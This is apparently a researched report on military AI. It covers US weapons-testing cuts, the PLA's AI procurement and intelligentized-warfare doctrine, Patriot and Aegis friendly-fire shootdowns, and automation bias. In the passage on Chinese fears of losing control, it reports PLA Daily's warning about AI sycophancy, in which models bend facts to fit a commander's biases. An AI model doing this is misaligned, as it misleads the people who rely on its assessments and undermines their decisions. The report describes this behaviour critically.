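Field feedback reveals common faults much more easily than rare ones. If a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, a unit that tries it 100 times has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. Testers would need about 3,000 uses for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. They can reduce that number by creating difficult conditions, but this takes time and expertise. A unit that wants to keep its new equipment also has little reason to try hard to break it.

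The Pentagon has an independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after failures that included deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by more than half, and its oversight list later shrank by 99 programs, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. CBS News reported that the Pentagon also ended all of a research institute's work for the office.

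The office still exists and published an annual report in March 2026. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that, although the changes had streamlined some processes, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

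These cuts came eight months before the AI strategy and affected weapons of every kind. They matter especially for AI because the Pentagon wants to field it quickly, and fast-track programs get the weakest oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on one such track, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The track is outside the office's formal mandate, and GAO suggested that Congress consider adding it. Congress had also ordered the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected its testing, but that report was overdue by May.

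## China's plan for "intelligentized" warfare

The Pentagon's hurry to field AI makes more sense if China is also in a hurry. China's government has written since at least 2019 that AI will change how wars are fought, and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have published thousands of requests for AI products. It is much harder to find out how much of this technology has reached PLA units.

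### Machines, networks, AI

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three stages. Mechanization gives a military ships, aircraft and tanks. Informatization links them through networks, so a ship can fire at a target that only an aircraft has detected. Intelligentization adds AI, which might compare reports from satellites, aircraft and ships, identify which of fifty contacts is an American destroyer, and recommend a missile to use against it. *Intelligentized warfare* is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons.

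The stages of China's military modernization overlap. The State Council Information Office's 2019 defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* translates the Chinese word, *zhinenghua*, as "intelligentized". The white paper also admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". It set goals of mostly completing mechanization by 2020, basically completing modernization by 2035, and having a world-class military by the middle of the century. In October 2020, the Communist Party announced a further goal for 2027, which includes intelligentization. The Department of Defense's 2025 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of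 China*, says that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

The PLA's doctrine is less advanced than its goals. In November 2020 it issued a trial version of new doctrine for joint operations, which combine the army, navy, air force and other services. The previous generation dated from 1999. In 2021 PLA writers began discussing "Multi-Domain Precision Warfare", now the core concept for a possible war with the United States. Commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American military system, such as a communications hub, and attack them with forces from several services at once. But the Department of Defense found that, as of 2024, the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare.

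### What the PLA wants AI to do

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) give the most detailed account of what the PLA wants in their CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and examined the ones related to sensing, command, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

Many of the requests for sensing concern the sea, where American submarines worry Chinese planners. The PLA wants software that can recognize a submarine from sonar recordings. It has also asked for forecasts of water temperature and studies of normal underwater noise. Temperature matters because sound bends as it passes between warm and cold water, and a model needs data on normal background noise to distinguish a submarine from it.

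For command, the PLA wants decision-support systems that combine intelligence reports, predict political unrest from news and social media, and help commanders plan a response. Most armed forces want something similar, but Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA also wants these systems because it distrusts its own officers' judgment and hopes software can compensate.

Requests related to weapons include software to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, and communications for drone swarms. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, well over twice the width of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest.

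The PLA also plans to use AI for "cognitive domain operations", its term for efforts to change what an enemy's public and leaders believe. One request described an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and use them to produce fakes. Chinese military researchers have complained that the PLA lacks people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Existing AI may help the PLA soonest with influence, because language models already write fluently in many languages without needing combat data, and an unconvincing post does the PLA little harm.

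### Requests, contracts and parades

The requests show what offices wanted to buy, but Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell from the documents whether anyone delivered a working product or whether the PLA adopted it. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Many offered little money and set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

The figure of 9,000 uses a broad definition of "AI-related" that covers any request that might involve AI software, hardware that could run such software, or data collection. One request for a security system included more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual ones because of their sensitivity, so others cannot easily check their interpretation.

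Contract awards are better evidence because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, of which only 338 won more than one. The rest, more than three-quarters, may each have sold the PLA a single trial product, though some could have won other contracts that the PLA did not publish.

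Chinese procurement records show the PLA's interest in language models, according to an investigation that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in October 2024 the PLA sought models from the Chinese company Zhipu to run on a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A notice that July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where staff practice attacks and defense. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the military has also explored using Chinese models to write software and run AI agents on isolated networks.

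Chinese military researchers also train their own systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The results are small, specialized models that can run locally without a large data center, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). Such models are practical for use on a ship or in a field headquarters. But papers and patents are evidence of research rather than deployment, and laboratories have much to gain from presenting their work as useful for defense.

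Parades are even weaker evidence. In September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The vehicles on display could be prototypes, and spectators cannot tell how much of their work the software does.

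The table compares what the PLA has requested with the evidence of use. The information on requests comes from the CSET study and the House investigation, and most of the evidence of use comes from the Department of Defense.

| Purpose | Example of a request | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Combine satellite, video and sonar data to find targets | The PLA is fielding automatic detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit |
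| Command | Forecast events and help plan a response | AI appears increasingly in exercises and training, but its influence on decisions is unclear |
| Weapons | Control more than 80 aircraft at once | Uncrewed systems appear increasingly in exercises, but their autonomy is unclear |
| Influence | Build a library of material for deepfakes | China reportedly uses generative AI in campaigns aimed at Taiwan |
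| Cyber operations | Use DeepSeek for practice attacks | The House committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek |

The evidence is strongest for sensing. China had more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018, and it would need software to process that many images. For command, China has no public record comparable to Maven's in Iran, good or bad.

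### Civil-military fusion and AI Plus

China's large state-owned defense companies have struggled to develop advanced AI, so the PLA looks to civilian companies for it. The policy of civil-military fusion (usually "military-civil fusion" in official texts) is meant to help technology and resources move between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 put himself in charge of the commission that runs it. In AI, the policy works through conferences, research grants, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks.

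The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes the route from commercial technique to procurement to wider use as a "whole-of-nation diffusion model". For example, a university might develop software that tracks migrating fish by sonar, and similar software could, with some changes, look for underwater drones. A grant pays for the changes, a conference introduces the researchers to a naval office, and the office offers a small contract, followed by larger ones if the trial goes well.

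The route is narrower in practice than that phrase suggests. According to CSET, eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most AI awards were state-owned companies or research institutes with defense ties. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes young start-ups. Graylin, who has long experience in the Chinese technology industry, points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China's AI companies compete fiercely with one another. The government also appears to have known little about DeepSeek's innovations before they became famous. People linked to a military cyber unit visited Zhipu's offices, but the House committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the unit, and they did not report what the visitors discussed.

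The Pentagon also buys models from commercial companies, so military-civil fusion is not uniquely Chinese. Anthropic was able to argue with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude, but a Chinese company would probably find it harder to resist the PLA. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the PLA may not need the makers' cooperation, because they publish the models for anyone to download. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, judges that China is likely improving its ability to mobilize civilian resources for military purposes.

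In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued AI Plus, a civilian plan for adopting AI in areas including science, industry, consumer goods and public services. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan could still help the PLA indirectly, by giving more companies experience in fitting AI into large organizations and more recruits experience in using it. For example, a company that has installed a language model for medical records in civilian hospitals could offer the same service to military ones, and the PLA has already looked into using AI for medical records and clinical decisions. Targeting would benefit much less, because few civilian companies have the images it requires, such as pictures of camouflaged missile launchers.

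### Has China chosen adoption over AGI?

Several Western analysts think China's strategy centers on adopting AI while the United States chases AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) relies mainly on a study session that the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, held in April 2025. State media used its headline to call for an "application-oriented" approach. Most delegates who discussed AGI at the 2024 meeting of China's legislature reportedly saw it as a distant goal. Graylin compares the United States to a hunter who stalks a stag alone while China collects hares, the small but reliable gains from using AI in factories, hospitals and offices.

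This is good evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted from industry, but some of the country's leading companies aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it a primary objective in early 2025. A government can promote adoption while its companies work on AGI, and it could take control of the results later. The evidence about officials also predates most of the progress of 2026, which may have changed their minds as it changed some minds in the United States.

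China might also emphasize adoption because it lacks the chips to race toward AGI. In 2024 it was still behind the West in the most advanced AI processors, according to the Department of Defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the department found export restrictions had held back China's AI industry, although smugglers had probably supplied DeepSeek and Huawei with American chips. If a shortage of chips is the reason, China's priorities could change once its own chips improve.

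However, after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval to buy it, and an American official indicated that none had been sold, as Graylin reports. If Beijing expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years, it would probably have bought every chip it could. But it may have been protecting Huawei's market in order to compete in a longer race without American suppliers.

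Adopting AI also requires chips. The PLA's procurement requests mention processors from Nvidia and AMD, and Reuters found demand for Huawei's among PLA-linked organizations, though it could not verify all the tenders, BusinessWorld reports. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, uses the procurement documents to argue for tighter controls.

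None of this shows that the PLA is good at adopting AI. Graylin believes that Chinese agencies approve new models with much less delay than the Pentagon, but he gives no figures for the PLA. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a CSIS study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, criticizes analyses of the Chinese military for focusing overwhelmingly on its improvements and strengths. Drawing partly on interviews with military personnel from six countries and territories who had dealt with the PLA directly, it concludes that new equipment and technology do not automatically make the PLA effective in war. The 9,000 requests are evidence of current gaps as well as possible future strengths, because armed forces rarely advertise for things they already do well.

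### What holds the PLA back

PLA officers, defense engineers and academics discuss many of these gaps openly. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 articles they published between 2020 and 2022. The writers generally saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many feared the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding AI. Some of their criticism may be self-interested, since an engineer who wants a larger budget has a reason to stress how far behind the country is. Most of the articles appeared before ChatGPT, so they may be out of date on what language models can do.

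China's leaders know that the PLA has not fought for decades. This is a particular problem for AI, because the PLA has no collection of its own battlefield images like the one Ukraine uses to train its drones. It can learn something from other countries' wars, and one PLA request was for software to translate Ukrainian documents and images quickly. The PLA is also training "blue force" units to imitate the American military in exercises, and it uses computer simulations to test its plans. But a model trained against a blue force learns how Chinese officers think Americans fight. If the officers are wrong, the model could fail in a war even after performing very well in every exercise.

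Fabricated records would make matters worse. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, maintenance records and evaluations among the possible effects of corruption in the PLA. Software trained on those maintenance records would predict equipment failures poorly. The errors might go unnoticed in peacetime, because the people who falsified the old records could also falsify the new ones.

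Joint operations are another weakness. PLA leaders and academics said the long wait for new doctrine had held back cooperation between the services, and the leaders admitted that they could not update it continuously. The PLA took 21 years to replace its doctrine, so it will have trouble with software that changes every few months. AI that combines data from the navy, air force and rocket force also requires those services to share it, which has been difficult even for the Pentagon.

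Command is centralized, and in many units a military commander shares it with a political commissar, who represents the Party. Jones and colleagues think this arrangement could cause confusion in combat and limit initiative. If software recommends a target in 30 seconds but the commander and commissar need 20 minutes to agree and get permission from above, faster software would save very little time.

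The same problem could make AI more attractive to the Party. A headquarters with better data can direct distant units itself and leave fewer decisions to officers it doesn't trust. But an enemy could cut the network, as Jones and colleagues recommend the United States try to do in a war. Officers who had relied on instructions from headquarters would then have to decide alone, with little practice.

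AI could also reduce some of these weaknesses. Jones and his co-authors expect the PLA to have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding and attacking targets that were not in the original plan. Maven was built for similar work. Most of the Chinese targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for finding, locating and tracking targets, so the PLA is at least trying to fix this problem. An exercise in which Chinese forces repeatedly hit moving targets they had not known about would be better evidence of progress than more requests.

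### Chinese fears of losing control

Chinese military writers also worry about AI that works quickly but badly. In June 2026, *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper described models changing the facts to suit a user's biases as a "severe threat".

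The warning exposes a problem in the PLA's plans for command. If its leaders want AI because they doubt their officers' judgment, they need a system that will contradict those officers. A sycophantic model would instead reinforce their views. A general who expected Taiwan's defenders to give up quickly might ask for an assessment, receive an argument for that view, and treat it as independent confirmation. Junior officers may already be reluctant to correct a superior, and could find it even harder when the model's output supports his view.

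For about a decade, some PLA writers have discussed a battlefield "singularity," the point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. An army that got there first might win, but its commanders would no longer fully control the fighting. That fits poorly with other Chinese military texts, which express confidence that the PLA can control a conflict's intensity by combining conventional strikes with nuclear and other strategic threats. To do so, its leaders would have to know what their own forces were doing and correctly judge how the enemy would respond. Probasco and colleagues worry that China may come to rely on AI to interpret foreign events, in which case a model might misclassify an American signal of restraint before Chinese leaders saw it.

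The Party keeps commissars in the armed forces to make sure the troops obey it, but a commissar cannot supervise decisions that software makes in seconds. The PLA may therefore keep people in the loop for political reasons, even where its engineers could automate the decisions.

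## What the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns show

Official inquiries have examined some of the worst mistakes American crews have made with automated air defenses. Patriot, the Army's main air-defense system, and Aegis, its counterpart on Navy ships, track objects by radar, label them and can launch missiles without an order. The Patriot software of 2003 applied fixed rules and would hardly count as AI today. But its crews, like people who supervise newer systems, had to notice when the machine was wrong, sometimes in under a minute.

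### How Patriot classifies a track

A track is the computer's record of one moving object. Patriot compares the object's speed, position, flight path and radio emissions with stored criteria and labels it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on any friendly aircraft should reply. The software treats a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

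In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats, but nothing launches until an operator approves, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, giving crews few chances to influence the software's choices. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and far more crowded air, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army's attitude changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle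 every step. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study.

### Three accidents in Iraq

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent toward a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

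Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute. FlightGlobal reported less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The British inquiry found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path would have changed and the computer would have reclassified it. But if a crew waits and the missile is real, the missile may destroy the radar and kill the crew.

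In another incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, describes this case in one sentence of its public summary, which is too little to separate any faults in the software from those in signals, training or command.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned them to ready. Hawley's 2017 account describes how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic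 missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared its target's expected position, it switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board and Hawley's earlier report say the F/A-18 itself was misclassified. The difference matters because better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles would do little about a track that didn't correspond to a real object. The 2017 account is more specific, but outsiders can't easily check it because the Army's inquiry reports were classified.

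The table separates the faults in the two shootdowns. It draws on the Ministry of Defence's findings for the Tornado and mainly on Hawley's later account for the F/A-18.

| Fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq might have | Interference created a false missile track |
| Identification signals | The aircraft's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode | No known role; a false track has no transponder |
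| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbor | The officer meant "prepare", but the order had the effect of "fire" |
| Training | Crews practiced on generic threats and learned little about spotting false alarms | The officer did not know, or forgot, that ready launchers would fire automatically |
| Command | Rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defense, and planners had routed aircraft without considering where the batteries were | Commanders relied on standby launchers instead of turning off automatic mode |

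A reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the shot. The IFF most likely did not reply because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use them.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor. Hawley called this hindsight and argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, which included trusting the machine. Kahn and colleagues found that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode would not have been enough if the person approved whatever the software recommended.

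### Four thousand friendly aircraft for every missile

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 percent. With so few cases, the long-run rate is very uncertain. If the engagements had been independent trials with a constant risk, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent.

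Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,500 flights. A pilot would care more about this risk per flight, and a battery commander about how often a launch hits the wrong object. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because none of the nine missiles Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths. The Board also saw a problem in the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles, which was more than 4,000 to one.

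Software that rarely misidentifies friendly aircraft can still produce mostly false alarms if those aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose it flags 99 percent of enemy missiles and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft. The share of alarms that are real is *d*/(*d* + *fN*), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *N* is the number of friendly aircraft per enemy missile. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile, this is 0.99/(0.99 + 4), or about 20 percent.

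Raising detection to 100 percent would barely help, because nearly all the errors come from the large number of friendly aircraft. The table shows how the share of alarms that are real changes with the mix of traffic, with detection held at 99 percent.

| Friendly objects per enemy missile | Real alarms at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | Real alarms at a 0.01% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
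| 100 | 91% | 99% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 71% |

The same software can therefore be trustworthy during a mass missile attack but dangerous on a quiet night when many aircraft are returning. Automatic mode suited the war Safeguard was designed for much better than it suited the war in Iraq.

These error rates are only illustrative. Over 41,000 flights, they would produce 41 false alarms, but Patriot destroyed two aircraft. Either the real software made fewer errors or crews dismissed most of its false alarms. The number of flights is also an imperfect measure of the chances for error, because one aircraft could pass several of the roughly 60 American and allied Patriot batteries. The Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

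A human check can help a great deal. If 20 percent of alarms are real targets, and an operator rejects 95 percent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, 83 percent of the approved alarms will be real. If the operator approves every alarm, the share stays at 20 percent. To do better, the operator needs evidence the software has not already used, such as a headquarters display of where friendly aircraft are, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had only a radio relay.

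IFF has the same weakness. Even if transponders work on 99 percent of friendly aircraft, there are 40 silent friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, so silence is poor evidence of an enemy.

### "Undisciplined automation"

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiries, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train, and traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier.

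The 2007 report calls the root problem undisciplined automation, which means automating tasks without considering how this affects the people who remain. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the software and crew would be together.

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Later software did not fully fix this, and training did not cover the errors. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in important crew positions. It assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes but never tested this assumption. By 2003 a culture of "trusting the system without question" had made automation bias likely.

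Hawley is not neutral, because he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and was ignored, but the Defense Science Board broadly agreed with him. It found that crews had learned to trust software that was largely automatic and poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq, and it recommended giving operators more control. Hawley also criticizes his own profession. Specialists in human performance had assessed Patriot for about 20 years, but they looked mostly at displays and controls and missed how much the operators' job had changed.

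### The Army and the Navy

Patriot and Aegis have similar automatic functions, and Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army and the Navy used them. Aegis crews can have the software query aircraft by IFF in a chosen area, assign identities or remove clutter, while still deciding on each launch themselves. Aegis also has an automatic mode like Patriot's.

The larger difference was in how the services prepared their people. Patriot training emphasized "rote drills" and quick reactions. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do manually even when the system was in an autonomous mode. The Navy also taught them that equipment could fail. A 1991 manual warned that IFF might be malfunctioning and advised having as many air units as possible look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, it told crews to assume the contact was an enemy,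 which would endanger a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The Navy's approach had already failed in 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, for an Iranian fighter and shot it down. Nearly 300 people died. Because the victims were civilians, this was not fratricide.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

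The crew overrode correct data, so the case fits algorithm aversion better than automation bias. But "aversion" may suggest a more deliberate choice than the crew made. Kahn and colleagues say the sailors did not seem to recognize what the system showed, and people can misread a display under stress without deciding to distrust it. More human control would not have solved this problem, because people already had control.

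The comparison is evidence that each service's approach has its own way of failing, but it does not establish which approach was safer. It sets accidents from two wars side by side without counting how often each service used its system or how many wrong shots its crews avoided. An Aegis cruiser shot down an American fighter in December 2024, a month after the study appeared.

### The Gettysburg shootdown of December 2024

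The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group backed by Iran. On December 22, Navy F/A-18s were returning to the ship at night, hours after the carrier's first strikes on Yemen. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system showed two of the jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both.

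The first jet's crew watched the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what others were treating as a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the staff's watch still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

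The Navy's 152-page investigation found faults of every kind that had contributed to the Patriot accidents:

- **Classification.** The crew identified friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead also had problems, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.
- **Identification signals.** The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
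- **Communications.** Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.
- **Training.** The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days.
- **Command.** The cruiser took no part in planning the day's strikes, although it was responsible for the group's air defense.

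The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and sailors' failure to challenge mistakes forcefully. The investigation, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. It held the Gettysburg's captain responsible for the decision to shoot. The Navy relieved him in January 2025.

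Public accounts of the investigation describe the shots as the captain's decision, with no indication that Aegis fired by itself. Automation still played a part, because the crew wrongly believed that their faulty equipment was working when it had failed to show them friendly aircraft. This resembles automation bias, although it did not require the software to recommend an attack. As with the records of the school in Minab, some people had better information than those who made the decision. The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, so the public cannot tell exactly how much each fault contributed.

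### Repairs after 2003 and the faults that returned

The quickest fix in Iraq was to restrict when Patriot could fire. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force required crews to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defense. This was often impractical against a ballistic missile, but by luck Iraq fired no more of them. According to Hawley, the Air Force still controlled Patriot's shots in 2017.

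The Army also made more lasting changes. It accepted that the system could be wrong and added oversight of engagement decisions. It taught crews how to question the system's labels and had them practice with situations like those in Iraq. It also developed new software and tested a command center meant to give battalions a better view of the airspace.

Hawley reported that in a 2006 test of that software, fratricides and the conditions that cause them were "still all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that operators of the new version needed more than the training standard provided. A decade later, similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer, and soldiers still left their assignments before they were truly proficient. Hawley's evidence ends there, so it may not describe Patriot crews in 2026.

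The Defense Science Board had named three main shortfalls: unreliable IFF, a poor shared picture of the air, and a largely automatic system whose operators trusted it too much. The first two recurred on the Navy's Gettysburg more than 20 years after the Army's Patriot accidents in Iraq. The Board had already been puzzled that poor IFF performance in exercises never led to a robust fix.

After the Gettysburg accident, the Navy found that the IFF fault also affected other types of ship. It has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems and started 15 training initiatives. Much of this work addresses faults in the connections between systems, which more automatic firing or more human approval would not fix. Better image recognition might help a crew identify an aircraft, but the crew would still have to learn when the software fails.

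### American jets lost in 2026

On March 2, 2026, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service later listed all three as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

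AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter, responding to Iranian drones, launched three air-to-air missiles at the American jets. If so, Patriot's automatic mode played no part in the losses. "Air defenses" might suggest Patriot, which Kuwait operates, and three days after the losses New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) called a Patriot missile the generally suspected cause and linked the case to AI weapons. But even if a Patriot battery fired, investigators would have to establish its mode and what its crew saw before anyone could blame automation.

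The war's fourth such loss came on December 4, when an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot survived. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, notes that the military has not released its full findings and that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". He also recalls that in 1994 American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq after failures of command, communication and identification, a mistake the pilots made without an automatic weapon.

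## Experiments on how far people trust a machine's advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept a machine's bad advice or refuse its good advice, because the experimenters know the right answer and decide when the machine gets it wrong. Inquiries into accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns cannot show how often either happens, because they examine only cases that went wrong. Most early studies of automation bias tested pilots or small groups of Americans. Since 2022, researchers have run larger experiments on military tasks, some of them with soldiers and officer cadets.

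### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow the machine's wrong advice.

The 2024 CSET study by Kahn and colleagues gives civilian examples of both errors. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a movie, failed to prevent the collision. In Britain, people trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran post offices. In targeting, an officer might overlook a school because the software did not mark it, or approve a target because the software recommended it.

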